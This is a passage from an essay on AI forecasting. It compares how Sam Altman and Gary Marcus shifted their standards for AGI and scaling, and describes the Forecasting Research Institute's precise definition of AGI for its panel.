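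The history of failed forecasts doesn't favour either side's methods. Simon and Newell worked in the symbolic tradition that Marcus wants to revive, and their forecasts failed too. Neural networks descended from the perceptron, with many layers and vastly more compute, can now recognise images and generate speech and text. A supporter of scale could conclude that the Navy was right about neural networks but expected results too soon, while a critic could point out that researchers first had to learn how to train the extra layers.

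### Moving the goalposts

Vague terms make it easy for both sides to change what would count as success. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". That August, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people defined it in so many ways. He was right, but the definitions had also varied in January. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), published between his two statements, had warned that the word creates an illusion of consensus.

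Marcus's standard changed in the other direction. He claimed in a March 2022 headline that deep learning was hitting a wall, and in a February 2025 headline in Fortune that *pure scaling* had failed to produce AGI. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are evidence against the first claim, because they are deep networks that became much better at reasoning, but not against the second, because OpenAI did more than enlarge them. Marcus had already attacked the argument from scaling laws and called for hybrid systems in the 2022 essay. But the later claim is much easier to defend, and he presented it as a vindication of the earlier essay.

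More precise definitions would make such changes easier to notice. The Forecasting Research Institute told its panel that an AGI must outperform 90 per cent of human professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and the human standard stays fixed at 2025 performance. The forecast still depends on the panel's opinion, because AGI will count as having arrived only when more than half the members agree that it has.
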